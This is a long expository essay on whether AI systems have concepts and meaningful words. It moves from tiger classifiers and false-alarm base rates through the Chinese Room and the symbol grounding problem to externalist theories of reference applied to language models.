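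| In front of the camera | Is it a tiger? | Likely verdict |
|---|---|---|
| White tiger | Yes, with a variant of a pigment gene | "Tiger", since the stripes remain |
| Dark-striped tiger from Similipal, in eastern India | Yes, with a variant of a gene that affects coat pattern | Uncertain; perhaps "tiger" with a low probability, perhaps another big cat |
| Tiger that has lost a leg | Yes | "Tiger", with little change in the score |
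| Stuffed toy tiger | No | "Tiger" or "teddy", which is also an ImageNet class |
| Photograph of a tiger | No | "Tiger", if it fills the frame |
| Sofa with tiger stripes | No | "Studio couch" from across the room; quite possibly "tiger" close up |

White tigers are easier to classify than they seem. Geirhos and colleagues found that networks recognised greyscale photographs as well as colour ones, and camera traps often take colourless pictures at night anyway. Similipal tigers are harder because their black stripes are so wide that they merge, which changes the texture that an ImageNet classifier is likely to use. A person who has only seen ordinary tigers might hesitate too, but could still recognise the face and build. SpeciesNet could avoid a wrong species label by returning only the cat family.

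A tiger with a missing leg doesn't meet the definition "four-legged striped cat", but the missing leg would barely change the output of a network that adds up evidence from small patches. This shortcut gives a better answer than the definition here because it doesn't depend on how the parts fit together, which is also why it fails on the sofa.

An image classifier receives only photographs. If someone holds a good print of a tiger up to the lens, the pixels can be nearly the same as if the animal were there, and a network that has only the pixels can't distinguish the two. It wasn't trained to, since a picture of a tiger poster would probably have been labelled "tiger" as well.

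Birch and Morris explain that in most cases a warm, moving body sets off a camera trap. A poster, a toy or a sofa in the forest would therefore usually go unphotographed until a warm animal walked past it. The heat sensor doesn't detect stripes, but it makes the whole device better at ignoring false tigers than the classifier is on its own.

Stripes can also identify individual tigers. India's 2018–19 survey used stripe-pattern software to identify 2,461 of them, according to Guinness World Records' *Largest camera-trap wildlife survey*. The software relies on differences between tigers' stripes that a species classifier has to ignore.

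### When most alarms are false

Suppose a detector catches 95% of tigers and raises a false alarm on 1% of other images. This sounds good. But suppose only one image in 1,000 shows a tiger. In 100,000 images there are 100 tigers, and the detector finds 95 of them. There are also 99,900 images without a tiger, and 1% of those is 999 false alarms. So the share of its "tiger" verdicts that are right is

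95 / (95 + 999) ≈ 0.087

or about 9%. To get this up to 90% without missing more tigers, the engineers would have to reduce false alarms from one in 100 to about one in 9,500.

One in 1,000 is a little low but plausible. Camera traps in India's 2022 tiger survey produced 47,081,881 photographs, of which 97,399, or about one in 483, showed tigers, according to Down To Earth's *Tiger Census 2022*. About 16% of the imaginary detector's alarms there would have been correct. On a test set in which half the pictures show tigers, it would be right 99% of the time, so a developer who reports only that figure gives rangers very little idea of what to expect. According to WWF's *Using the power of AI to identify and track species*, SpeciesNet is right 98.7% of the time when it labels a picture as containing an animal, but that figure could also be lower on cameras that mostly photograph waving grass.

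A detector that is wrong in nine alarms out of ten clearly still tracks tigers in one sense. It is 95 times as likely to raise an alarm at a tiger as at anything else, so an alarm raises the odds of a tiger from 1 to 999 up to 95 to 999. It is right far more often when it stays silent, since only five of the 98,906 images it passes over contain a tiger. A ranger who checks its alarms looks at 1,094 pictures instead of 100,000. But most of the things that set it off are not tigers, and a villager who ran indoors at every alarm would soon start ignoring them.

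A second picture may help. If the detector's errors on the two pictures were independent, two alarms in a row would be right about 90% of the time. But the errors are rarely independent, because a bush that looks like a tiger in one picture still looks like one in a picture taken a second later.

The 9% also depends on how common tigers are. If the same detector, with the same weights, were moved to a zoo enclosure where half the pictures show a tiger, 99% of its alarms would be correct. It would be odd if the move changed what its "tiger" output stands for. So we can't say that the output stands for whatever usually triggers it, at least if we count every image the detector receives. Theories of when a response is an error need a better account of what the output stands for.

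### A different concept, or the same one badly applied

We can interpret all these mistakes in two ways. The network may have its own concept, something like "tiger-textured", and apply it correctly. In that case, when it labels a sofa cushion "tiger", it has put the cushion in the right category, and we are wrong to call that category "tiger". Or the network may have roughly our concept of a tiger and misapply it, as people do at dusk.

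The experiment by Ilyas and colleagues is the best evidence that the classifier has a different concept from ours. If the invisible patterns were random faults, a network could hardly use them to learn to sort real photographs. The cat with elephant skin is further evidence, because ResNet-50 systematically classifies such images by texture, while people classify them by shape. Similarly, if a tribe sorted animals by the feel of their skin, a zoologist would conclude that it had a different concept of elephants, not that it kept misidentifying them.

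One argument for the other reading is that the labels people gave in training set the target, and the network gets closer to it when the training improves. Training on repainted photographs moved a network of the same design most of the way towards human answers about shape, and training on attacks made its mistakes more like ours. *Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes the second result as a sign that better methods may fix most of the problem. One of its readers replies that such training only treats symptoms, by teaching the network to put less weight on particular features. But even if the repair is real, the repaired network has new weights, and the fact that a network could learn to sort as we do doesn't show that the old one already had that target.

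A classifier's errors probably shouldn't all be interpreted the same way. Missing a tiger that was a grey smear in the rain looks like bad application, because a clearer picture would have corrected the error. But when the classifier labels a sharp picture of a cat with elephant skin as an elephant, it looks like a different way of sorting, since a clearer picture would only make the skin more obvious. We can test whether a better view removes an error without deciding what the network's labels mean.

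A bare classifier, though, may not have a concept of tigers on either reading of "concept". A person who mistakes a toy for a tiger at dusk can walk up to it, feel the plush and correct the mistake, because it conflicts with their other beliefs about tigers. ResNet-50 has only a row of weights and a score for tigers, so if it makes the same mistake, someone else has to notice.

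## The symbol grounding problem

ResNet-50 can find tigers in photographs but can't answer questions about them. A program that converses in text can, but it isn't obvious that its answers mean anything to it. Searle argued in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980) that running a program isn't enough to produce understanding, however good its answers are.

### The Chinese Room

Searle, a philosopher at Berkeley, took his main example from Roger Schank's group at Yale, which had written a program that answered questions about short stories. If a man in a story stormed out of a restaurant after getting a burnt hamburger, the program could answer that he hadn't eaten it, even though this wasn't in the story. Supporters of what Searle called strong AI believed that such a program literally understood the story. Searle had no objection to weak AI, the view that computers are useful tools for studying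 the mind.

Searle imagines himself locked in a room with a large stock of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. He knows no Chinese. The rules tell him which characters to hand out when certain other characters come in, and he identifies them all purely by shape. With good enough rules, his answers are as good as a native speaker's. If someone asks in Chinese whether tigers have stripes, he hands out the correct answer without knowing that the question is about tigers. He argues that a computer following such rules has nothing that he lacks, so it doesn't understand Chinese either.

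Searle, in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, a later address, restated the argument in a form that is close to this:

1. A program consists purely of formal operations on symbols, or syntax.
2. Minds have mental content, or semantics.
3. Syntax is not the same as semantics, and is not enough to produce it.
4. Therefore, a program on its own is not enough for a mind.

Most of the dispute is about the third premise. Searle calls it a simple logical truth, but only its first half is simple. The second half, that no amount of syntax could produce semantics, needs support, and the room is supposed to provide it. The conclusion is also narrower than people often assume. Searle denied only that running the right program is enough for thinking. He thought that machines can think, because brains are machines, and that other materials might do what neurons do.

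According to the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but he is only one part of a system that does, along with the rulebook, the scratch paper and the stock of characters. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do all the work in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. To those who insist that a separate subsystem in him does, Searle replies that the man's English subsystem knows that "hamburgers" refers to hamburgers, while the Chinese one knows only which squiggle follows which. He also argues that if input, output and a program in between were enough for understanding, stomachs might understand things too, since one can describe digestion as information processing.

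This answer assumes that if a person doesn't understand something, no part of him does. That isn't obvious, since a man's immune system can distinguish viruses he has never heard of, though Searle would probably call this a metaphor. The memorised version is also much harder to imagine than it sounds. A language model with a billion weights, which is small by current standards, does roughly a billion multiplications for each token. At one per second, the man would need more than thirty years to produce a single token, so our intuitions about what would happen in him may be unreliable. But the systems reply doesn't explain how the extra size would turn syntax into meaning.

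The robot reply is to give the computer a camera and limbs. Searle points out that this concedes that manipulating symbols isn't enough. He then imagines himself inside the robot. Some of the characters he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out move the legs, but he doesn't know this. The robot could run away when a tiger walked into view, even though Searle was only matching characters to other characters.

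However, some device must have turned the camera's signal into characters before they reached him. If that device produces a particular character whenever a tiger is in view, and rarely otherwise, then the character has a connection to tigers that nothing in the original room had. The connection exists even if the man doesn't know about it. The character may have a meaning that he doesn't know, or the connection may not be the kind that gives a symbol meaning.

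### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), Harnad asked how the meaning of a system's symbols could be intrinsic to the system, instead of depending on the people who interpret them. His problem concerned only symbolic AI, and he was hopeful that it could be solved. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) poses a similar question about the vectors in neural networks. According to that paper, Searle was criticising networks as well as symbolic programs.

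His definition of a symbol system has eight parts:

1. It has arbitrary physical tokens, such as marks on paper or states of a computer.
2. It manipulates them by explicit rules.
3. The rules are also made of tokens.
4. The rules depend only on the tokens' shapes.
5. They work by combining and recombining tokens.
6. Some tokens are basic.
7. Others are strings built from the basic ones.
8. Someone can systematically interpret the whole system as being about something.

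The program that stored IS-A(TIGER,CAT) meets these criteria if it also stores a rule for chaining such statements. Given IS-A(CAT,ANIMAL), it can then write IS-A(TIGER,ANIMAL). A thermostat behaves as if it were following the rule "turn on the furnace below 70 degrees", but it doesn't meet the criteria because that rule isn't written anywhere inside it.

Harnad's comparison with a Chinese-Chinese dictionary has two versions. In the hard version, someone has to learn Chinese as a second language from the dictionary alone. The entry for "tiger" leads only to other characters, whose entries lead to still more, so the learner never finds out what any of them means. Codebreakers have done something like this with ancient scripts, but they already had a first language and some idea of what ancient people were likely to write about.

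In the version that Harnad thinks is impossible, the person has to learn Chinese as a *first* language from the dictionary, with no other language to translate into and no experience of the world to match against the entries. He thinks a purely symbolic model of the mind is really in this situation. In a footnote he adds that access to all of Chinese literature wouldn't help. He doesn't prove this, and a whole literature has far more structure than a dictionary, but he anticipated the dispute about language models by about thirty years.

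Defenders of symbolic AI replied that the symbols only had to be connected to the world "in the right way". Harnad thought this phrase left most of the problem unexplained, because picking out the things that symbols refer to is a large part of what minds do. The size of image classifiers supports his view. A network that recognises tigers takes up megabytes, far more than a program that stores facts about them, which can fit on a page.

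### Building "tiger" from cats and stripes

Harnad's own proposal starts with the senses and adds symbols last. The first component is the iconic representation, an internal copy of the pattern that an object produces on the sense organs. A person can compare two such copies to judge whether two animals look the same and, if not, how different they are. Harnad calls this discrimination, and it doesn't require knowing what either animal is.

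To identify an animal as a tiger, a person needs categorical representations, which keep only the features that reliably distinguish members of a category from things they might be confused with. Icons are not enough, because there are countless icons of tigers, from every angle and in every light, and they blend into icons of leopards and striped cushions. A few categorical representations may be innate, but most are learned. Harnad suggests that a neural network could learn them from icons and feedback about their names.

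A categorical representation of tigers is therefore a recogniser, and the training he describes is much like an image classifier's. Which features work depends on what tigers must be distinguished from. Orange fur distinguishes them from zebras but not from foxes. ResNet-50's reliance on texture shows that a network can learn features that work on its training photographs but fail on an image of a cat with elephant skin.

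Once a name is attached to a categorical representation, it can serve as an elementary symbol in a symbol system, and names can be combined. Harnad's example is

"zebra" = "horse" & "stripes"

Someone who had learned to identify horses and stripes, but had never seen a zebra, could identify one on first meeting it with the help of this string. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the two simpler words. A parallel definition for tigers would be

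"tiger" = "cat" & "stripes" & "large"

A newcomer who knew house cats and had learned the words "large" and "striped" could probably pick out the tiger at a zoo that also had lions, leopards and zebras. "Large" excludes tabbies. The newcomer must also understand that the stripes have to be on the cat, because otherwise a lion lying on a striped blanket would fit the description. They might still mistake a life-size toy for a tiger, and might not recognise a Similipal tiger, whose stripes merge.

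The phrase "large cat with stripes" can convey how to recognise a tiger in 22 characters because the listener can already recognise large things, cats and stripes. The phrase picks out these three abilities and indicates how to combine them. Words can convey how to recognise something in this way, but only if the listener has learned enough other words by some other route.

### The fewest words one must learn directly

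Harnad claims only that some words must be elementary, not that "horse" and "stripes" are among them. In *The Latent Structure of Dictionaries* (2014), Vincent-Lamarre, Blondin Massé and colleagues, including Harnad, tried to count how many words must be elementary. They treated a dictionary as a graph, with an arrow from each word in a definition to the word being defined. They counted only content words such as nouns, verbs and adjectives, and left out function words such as "the" and "with".

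Suppose someone already knows a set of words *U*. Another word is definable from *U* if every word in its definition is either in *U* or definable from *U*. *U* is a grounding set if every other word in the dictionary is definable from *U*.

| Word | Definition | Words it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| tiger | a cat with stripes | cat, stripe |
| cat | an animal that is not a dog | animal, dog |
| dog | an animal that is not a cat | animal, cat |
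| animal | anything like a cat or a dog | cat, dog |
| stripe | a line | line |
| line | a stripe | stripe |

No definition uses "tiger", so removing it makes no other word harder to learn. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues repeatedly remove such words and call the remaining words the kernel. In this example, the kernel is the other five words.

A learner who knows only "cat" and "stripe" can work out "line" and "tiger" but gets stuck on the rest, because "dog" depends on "animal" and "animal" depends on "dog". Learners get stuck on circuits, which are chains of definitions that lead back to their starting point. A set of words is a grounding set exactly when it contains at least one word from every circuit. Graph theorists call such a set a feedback vertex set.

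To find the smallest one, let *x*(word) be 1 if the learner must know the word in advance and 0 otherwise. We then make the total as small as possible while satisfying one condition for each circuit:

x(cat) + x(dog) ≥ 1

x(cat) + x(animal) ≥ 1

x(dog) + x(animal) ≥ 1

x(stripe) + x(line) ≥ 1

Adding the first three conditions gives 2 × [x(cat) + x(dog) + x(animal)] ≥ 3, so the learner needs at least two of those words. The last condition requires one more word, so the minimum is three. "Cat", "dog" and "stripe" are enough, because "animal" follows from the first two, "line" from the third, and "tiger" from "cat" and "stripe". Six sets of this size work, and none of them includes "tiger".

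Real dictionaries contain a vast number of circuits, and no known method solves every problem of this kind quickly. An optimisation program found exact answers for two smaller dictionaries by adding conditions only when they were needed. Several days of computing produced answers close to the minimum for two larger ones.

| Dictionary | Words analysed | Kernel | Smallest grounding set found |
|---|---|---|---|
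| Cambridge | 25,132 | 2,241 | 373 |
| Longman | 31,026 | 2,326 | 452 |
| WordNet | 85,195 | 9,802 | 1,094 |
| Merriam-Webster | 91,388 | 10,955 | 1,396 |

The grounding sets make up between 1.3% and 1.5% of the words analysed. The Cambridge and Longman dictionaries were meant to define everything using about 2,000 common words. This was not fully achieved, but a few hundred words would have been enough in principle.

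In practice a learner would need many more words. Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues ignored word order, so "an animal that tigers eat" and "an animal that eats tigers" counted as the same definition. They also used only the first meaning of each word for each part of speech. *Approaching the Source of Symbol Grounding with Confluent Reductions* (2025) also notes this limitation and the difficulty of automatically working out which meaning a word has in a definition. Dictionary definitions are also short and approximate, so knowing every word in one often isn't enough to recognise the thing it defines.

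The words in the minimal sets also complicate Harnad's picture. People tend to learn kernel words earlier and use them more often than other words, which fits the idea that they are basic. But part of each minimal set comes from a densely interconnected core of the kernel, and those words are less concrete on average than other words in the core, so a minimal set isn't simply a list of things one can point at. It is fairly clear how a recogniser could ground "stripe" but much less clear how one could ground an abstract word, although Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues suggest that people can learn even "misfortune" from examples.

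### Smuggled meaning and naming games

Taddeo and Floridi reviewed eight proposed solutions, including Harnad's, in *Solving the Symbol Grounding Problem* (2005) and rejected them all. They required a solution to meet the "zero semantical commitment condition". Under this condition, the agent can't start with any meanings installed, and nobody can upload meanings to it. The agent may have sensors, motors, algorithms and other resources of its own, as long as none of these already contains the meaning the theory is supposed to explain.

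Taddeo and Floridi test Harnad's proposal on an imaginary agent called PERC, which has a video camera and neural networks and is supposed to form categories such as "quadruped animal" from what it sees. If its networks learn from labelled examples, the people who chose the labels supplied the category. If they learn without labels, they still need built-in biases, and someone has to check whether the groups they find make sense. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that in both cases the meaning comes from outside the agent. By this standard the "tiger" row in ResNet-50 clearly fails, because people labelled the photographs it was trained on.

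Children might fail the condition too. A child who calls a leopard a tiger is corrected by a parent who already knows the word, and evolution has given the child a visual system with biases. If correction and inherited biases count as meaning supplied from outside, then human words aren't grounded, which can't be right. If they don't count, it is unclear why PERC's training should. One could reply that the condition concerns how meaning could arise in the first place, before there were any competent speakers. That is a good question, but a harder one than what makes a particular child's or machine's word mean tigers. Taddeo and Floridi later proposed their own solution, based on action, but at least one critic has argued that it doesn't meet their condition either.

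The AI researcher Luc Steels took a very different view, declaring in the title of a 2008 chapter that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. His evidence was a series of experiments in which artificial agents, some with robot bodies, invented words by playing games. In a typical game, two agents look at the same scene, which might contain several coloured shapes. The speaker chooses one and looks for a category that distinguishes it from the rest, creating one if necessary. It then utters its word for that category, inventing one if it has none. The hearer guesses which object the speaker means and points to it. If the guess is right, both agents strengthen the link between word and category. If it is wrong, the speaker points to the right object and the hearer adjusts. After many games, the population has developed shared words and similar categories without a programmer supplying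 either.

These experiments answer part of Taddeo and Floridi's objection, because nobody labels the scenes. A strict critic could still object that the designers supplied the game, the goal of agreeing and the convention that pointing picks something out. Some of these look like ordinary resources that the condition allows, but a convention about pointing is close to being a meaning. Searle would object instead that he could sit inside one of the robots and follow its rules without knowing that the game was about colours.

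*Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?* examines Floridi's and Steels's versions of the problem and proposes its own, which suggests that part of the disagreement is about what the problem is. Steels showed how agents can create words that reliably pick out things they perceive. He has a strong case, at least for colours, if this is what grounding means. But if the words must also mean something to the agents, more experiments with coloured shapes won't settle whether the words are grounded.

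### Does the problem apply to language models?

Under Harnad's original definition, the symbol grounding problem perhaps shouldn't apply to language models. They are neural networks, which he excluded from symbol systems in 1990 because he thought their connections didn't combine and recombine according to a formal syntax that one could systematically interpret. But a text-only model receives only arbitrary token numbers as input, so the dictionary example still seems relevant.

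The philosopher Reto Gubelmann argued in 2024 that the problem doesn't apply to language models. He traced it to the theory that thinking consists of manipulating inner symbols. Anyone who accepts that theory has to explain how the symbols get their meaning, but we needn't think of language models this way. According to Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Gubelmann also relies on Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea that the meaning of a word is its use. Training on human feedback brings a model into some of the practices that govern how people use words, and on this view its words then have meaning.

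Floridi and colleagues reply that a system can be used within a practice without taking part in it. A person who claims that tigers eat deer can give reasons and be held responsible if the claim is false. A model that gets negative feedback merely has its weights adjusted. This is a fair description of training, but their further claim that taking part requires conscious agency needs more argument than they give. Gubelmann's view, at least as they report it, also has the awkward consequence that a model could write the same sentence about tigers before and after training on human feedback, and only the second sentence would mean anything.

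Harnad thinks the symbol grounding problem does apply to language models. He distinguishes two versions of the Turing test, which tests whether people can tell a machine from a human. T2 covers only verbal ability, while T3 also requires a robot body that can do everything in the world that a person can do. In *Category Learning, Turing Testing, LLMs & Symbol Grounding*, he counts language models as T2 systems and says that grounding requires T3 abilities. In his view, a system must learn categories by trial and error, finding out what to do with each kind of thing and getting feedback when it does the wrong thing, so being able to name the things in a camera image isn't enough.

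Harnad doesn't require direct experience of everything, so his account allows for the fact that most people have never done anything with a tiger except look at one. Once people have learned enough categories directly to cover a minimal grounding set, they can learn the rest from descriptions. "Tiger" could be one of the words they learn that way. Harnad argues that a text-only model can't do this because it has no directly grounded words to start from.

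In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with ChatGPT-4o, Harnad (2024) denies that ChatGPT understands but admits that we don't know how it can do so much without understanding. The paper compares such a model to a super-dictionary that can extend a definition for as long as the reader likes. Harnad bets that the super-dictionary's minimal grounding sets would be about as large as an ordinary dictionary's. He hasn't calculated them, but the bet is reasonable if most of the extra text uses familiar words.

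Even readers who reject the rest of his position should find it easy to accept that a teacher's words have to be grounded only for the learner, not for the teacher. A printed dictionary can help a reader recognise a tiger without having any experience of tigers. A text-only model can do the same, and can also answer the reader's follow-up questions about how to tell tigers from leopards.

Floridi and colleagues defend a similar conclusion with a formal model. A person with a question consults texts and interprets them, arriving at a set of propositions about the world. Alternatively, the person writes a prompt, a language model produces an output, and the person interprets that. For a question *h*, the model's answer counts as sound if

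P_AI(h) ⊆ P_human(h)

Here P_AI(h) is the set of propositions a person takes from the output, and P_human(h) is the set that an ideally informed person could get from reliable texts. If the question is what wild tigers eat, and reliable texts support "deer" and "wild boar", the answer "deer" is sound but incomplete. "Deer and bamboo" is unsound because "bamboo" is not in P_human(h). Floridi and colleagues define hallucination as this kind of failure.

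The human side of their diagram has an extra arrow from people to the world, which stands for experience, and the language model's side has no such arrow. They therefore say that models *circumvent* the grounding problem without solving it, because the models exploit texts by people whose words were already grounded. The formula is useful for classifying errors, but it doesn't prove this conclusion, because the missing arrow is an assumption about the model. Someone who thinks that text connects a model to tigers indirectly would draw the diagram differently.

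In a comment on their paper, Harnad agrees that language models aren't grounded but objects to the word "circumvent". He prefers "cheating", because the models pass T2 using an enormous store of text written by grounded people, a possibility Turing didn't explicitly consider. People also learn most of what they know about tigers from others, so borrowing can't be his whole complaint. He objects that the models have no direct grounding beneath what they borrow. He also finds the experience arrow incomplete because it leaves out acting on things.

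They disagree more seriously about robots. Harnad would count a robot that passed T3 as grounded. Floridi and colleagues leave open whether some future robot could be grounded, but they deny that current robots and image-trained models are, because, they argue, these systems process digital representations and not the world itself. They describe a picture of a coffee cup as a representation that people made with a device, and so as more human content. This description fits a catalogue photograph better than one from a camera trap that a tiger set off when nobody was there. It is also unclear why a camera's signal should count as a mere representation when a retina's doesn't. Floridi and colleagues appeal to the richness of human experience and the social practices around it, but a robot that fled from real tigers and learned from its mistakes would have at least some connection to tigers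 that no human author had supplied.

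## Referring to tigers without being able to recognise them

Harnad and Floridi disagree about robots, but both look for a word's connection to tigers in what the individual using the word has sensed and done. Since the 1970s, many philosophers of language have instead favoured externalism about reference, the view that what a word refers to depends at least partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as how other people have used the word. If that is right, someone may be able to refer to tigers without being able to tell one from a leopard.

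Externalists reject a view usually traced to Gottlob Frege and Bertrand Russell. Koch, in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, describes it roughly as follows. Competent users of a name associate it with a description that only one thing fits, or that one thing fits best, and the name refers to that thing. For "tiger", the description might be "large striped cat of Asia". On this view, a speaker with the wrong description would be talking about another animal, or about nothing.

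### Striped reptiles and beech trees

The philosopher Saul Kripke criticised this view in his 1970 lectures, *Naming and Necessity*. One of his examples was a dictionary definition of the tiger as a large, four-legged, meat-eating cat, tawny yellow with blackish stripes. A three-legged tiger is not a contradiction, so the definition can't state what every tiger must be like. Kripke thought we could even discover that tigers had none of the features by which we identify them, because an optical illusion or some other error had misled everyone who saw them. We would then say that we had been wrong about tigers, whereas the description theory implies we should say that there had never been any.

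Kripke also imagined explorers finding animals that looked just like tigers but turned out to be reptiles. He thought we would deny that these were tigers. An animal is a tiger because it belongs to the same kind as the animals people have been calling tigers, and stripes are only a convenient way of finding members of that kind.

Hilary Putnam defended a similar view. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) explains that, on this view, speakers intend to refer to the same kind of thing as other speakers do, and the relevant science, such as chemistry for "water" or biology for "tiger", determines what counts as the same kind. A speaker can have this intention without knowing any biology, as people did for centuries before anyone had heard of genes.

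These verdicts are intuitions about imaginary cases, and people don't always respond to real discoveries as those intuitions predict. When jade turned out to be two different minerals, jadeite and nephrite, people went on calling both jade. "Weed" has never been a botanical category. So a noun follows the scientists' classification only if its speakers use it that way. Speakers mostly do use "tiger" that way, which is why a white tiger counts as a tiger and a toy doesn't.

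Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers is another compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, use this thought experiment to show that two groups of speakers can have the same beliefs and refer to different things. Before anyone knew chemistry, people on both planets believed that what they called "water" was a clear liquid that fell as rain. But the word referred to H₂O here and to XYZ there, because its history on each planet involved a different liquid.

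Suppose the forests of Twin Earth contain Kripke's reptiles instead of tigers. A hunter there and a hunter here could have identical recognisers, down to the last connection between neurons, and still refer to different animals when they say "tiger". So having a recogniser for tigers is not enough to refer to them. The ranger's camera is a simpler example, since it detects tigers without using a word for them.

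A recogniser isn't necessary for reference either. Like many people, Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech. Someone in this position may know only that both are trees. But if they point at an elm and say "this is a beech", they have said something false, which would be true if their word "beech" also covered elms. Putnam explained this by the division of linguistic labour, in which most speakers use "beech" for whatever tree the experts use it for, and only the experts need to be able to recognise one.

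People need experts less often to identify tigers, because most adults can recognise a whole one. But a customs officer who finds a jar of powder labelled "tiger bone" probably can't tell whether the powder came from a tiger or a cow. The officer has to send it to a laboratory, but is still asking a question about tigers.

### Linking words to words and words to things

The philosopher Diego Marconi divided a speaker's command of a word into two abilities, a distinction Millière and Buckner also describe. Inferential competence is the ability to connect words with other words, by giving definitions, finding synonyms, translating or drawing conclusions. Someone who knows that tigers are cats, and therefore mammals, has some inferential competence. Referential competence is the ability to apply words to things, for example by calling a furry animal "cat" or fetching a hammer when asked for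 one.

Brain damage can leave people unable to recognise things whose names they still understand. People with visual agnosia can see but can't recognise what they see. One such patient, whom the psychologists Glyn Humphreys and Jane Riddoch studied in the 1980s, could define a carrot in detail when he heard the word, but when he saw a drawing of one he suggested that it might be some sort of brush. In 1976 Kenneth Heilman and colleagues described the opposite pattern in a patient who could still name objects despite understanding very little language.

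These cases support Marconi's distinction, but they don't show two neatly separate stores of knowledge. Many people with visual agnosia can still recognise objects by touch, so they can still connect objects with words, though not by sight.

Referential competence is different from reference. Putnam had very little referential competence with "elm" and "beech", yet both words referred when he used them. A text-only model has a great deal of inferential competence with "tiger" but, without a camera or images, can't exercise referential competence. ResNet-50 has some referential competence, if labelling a photograph counts, but no inferential competence. On an externalist view, these facts about competence don't settle whether "tiger" refers when either system uses it.

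### Peano and the ants

Mandelkern and Linzen apply externalism to language models with an example about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano. Suppose that ants leave a trail in the sand that happens to look like the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and that Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the same sentence in a text message. The ants have said nothing, but Luke has said something about Peano, even though it is false because Kurt Gödel proved this result.

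Luke had never heard of Peano until he read one short, mistaken article. His only substantial belief about Peano is false of Peano and true of Gödel, so the description theory implies that his word "Peano" refers to Gödel, which is clearly wrong. Mandelkern and Linzen conclude that Luke's word refers to Peano because he picked it up from a community whose use of it goes back to Peano. If a language model trains on the same article and produces the same sentence, is it like Luke or like the ants?

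For the word "tiger", their argument that it may be like Luke comes to this:

1. A word can refer to tigers because of its history in a speech community, even if the speaker has no experience of tigers and can't recognise them.
2. The word "tiger" in a model's training text has such a history.
3. A model that learns from this text becomes part of the speech community, in whatever sense reference requires.
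4. Therefore, the model's word "tiger" refers to tigers.

Luke's case strongly supports the claim about history, though he isn't completely ignorant. He believes that Peano is someone people call "Peano", and some philosophers still defend the description theory by appealing to beliefs of this kind. But that belief wouldn't help him find Peano at a party. Luke also knows that Peano was a person. If he thought that "Peano" was a kind of soup, we might doubt that he was talking about Peano at all, as Davidson did in the case of the beavers. Perhaps a speaker must be able to draw a few of the usual inferences. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that this requirement would hardly exclude language models, since connections between words are what they learn best.

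The claim about training text is the least controversial of the three. People wrote most of that text to talk about the world, and many of them used the word "tiger" for the animal. Some used it for Tiger Woods or the German tank. Some text now comes from other models, and a model's sentence about tigers can pass on reference to the animal only if that model's words already refer.

The weak point is the claim that models belong to the community. Mandelkern and Linzen admit that they have no decisive argument for it. They point out that models use language in ordinary ways and so look much more like Luke than like the ants, but they call this only prima facie evidence.

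They end with a thought experiment about Izzy, who has spent his whole life in a sensory deprivation chamber. His only contact with the world is a screen that shows him text and sends the messages he thinks of. He gradually learns to write things like "Get me out of here!" and "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". Most people would probably agree that he has joined our speech community and is referring to Peano. The case is good evidence that isolation from the world doesn't prevent reference. But Izzy is a human who wants to get out. Someone who thinks joining a community takes a mind, with wants and intentions, can accept all this and still deny that a language model's words refer.

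### Borrowing a word on purpose

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) develop this objection in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They accept that we can refer to things we know almost nothing about. But they argue that a word has a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces it has the right intentions, and that language models can't have them.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's main example is the ambiguous word "bat". Sita sees something stuck in a window, thinks it is the flying mammal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a baseball bat, so they naturally take her to be talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had a more natural interpretation available. The spoken sentence "There is a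 tiger outside the museum" is ambiguous in the same way, since it could be about an animal or a tank.

They then turn to Kripke, who wrote that anyone who picks up a name from another person must intend, at the time, to go on using it for the same thing. If he hears "Napoleon" and decides it would be a nice name for his pet aardvark, he has the name but hasn't borrowed its reference. So Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that Mandelkern and Linzen need both externalism and "weak deference", the view that picking up a word through contact with a community is enough to give it the community's meaning, and that Kripke rejected weak deference.

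The intentions Hattiangadi and Schoubye have in mind are implicit, so a speaker doesn't have to consciously decide to follow English usage before saying "tiger". Someone who understands both senses of "bat" has two concepts, and her implicit intention to talk about the mammal consists in the mammal concept leading her to say the word. They argue that models have nothing like this. Tokenisers cut text into pieces for efficiency, often without regard to units of meaning, and the token for "bat" gets the same vector whichever meaning the writer had in mind. A transformer has learned only to predict the next token, and it could process protein sequences or the brain activity of a fish in the same way, so they see no sign that it represents its tokens as words.

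They say we still find the output useful because we treat it as if a competent speaker had written it, and they call the result "ersatz meaning". If someone asks a model which mammals can fly and it answers "bats", the reader takes the word to mean the animal and learns something true, although strictly the model's word meant neither the animal nor the equipment.

The technical part of this argument is its weakest. Millière and Buckner use the example of "bank" to explain that older systems were limited to a single fixed vector for each word. In a transformer, attention changes a token's starting vector to fit the surrounding text, as Keller and Eisenmann's baseball example illustrates. The state that leads a model to write "bat" after a page about caves therefore differs from the one that does so after a page about baseball. This difference doesn't prove that either state is about bats.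 But on Hattiangadi and Schoubye's own account, an implicit intention is an inner representation that corresponds to one meaning and causes the word, and researchers can look inside a model for states that play this role. Whether such a state represents bats is a question about the content of internal states rather than about words.

Their description of next-token prediction also proves little about whether models have intentions. The newsletter writer anotherpanacea, in *Denotation Without Answerability*, replies to arguments of this kind that a similar description of firing neurons would mention no intentions either, and yet people have them. This reply is fair, but it isn't a reason to think that models have intentions.

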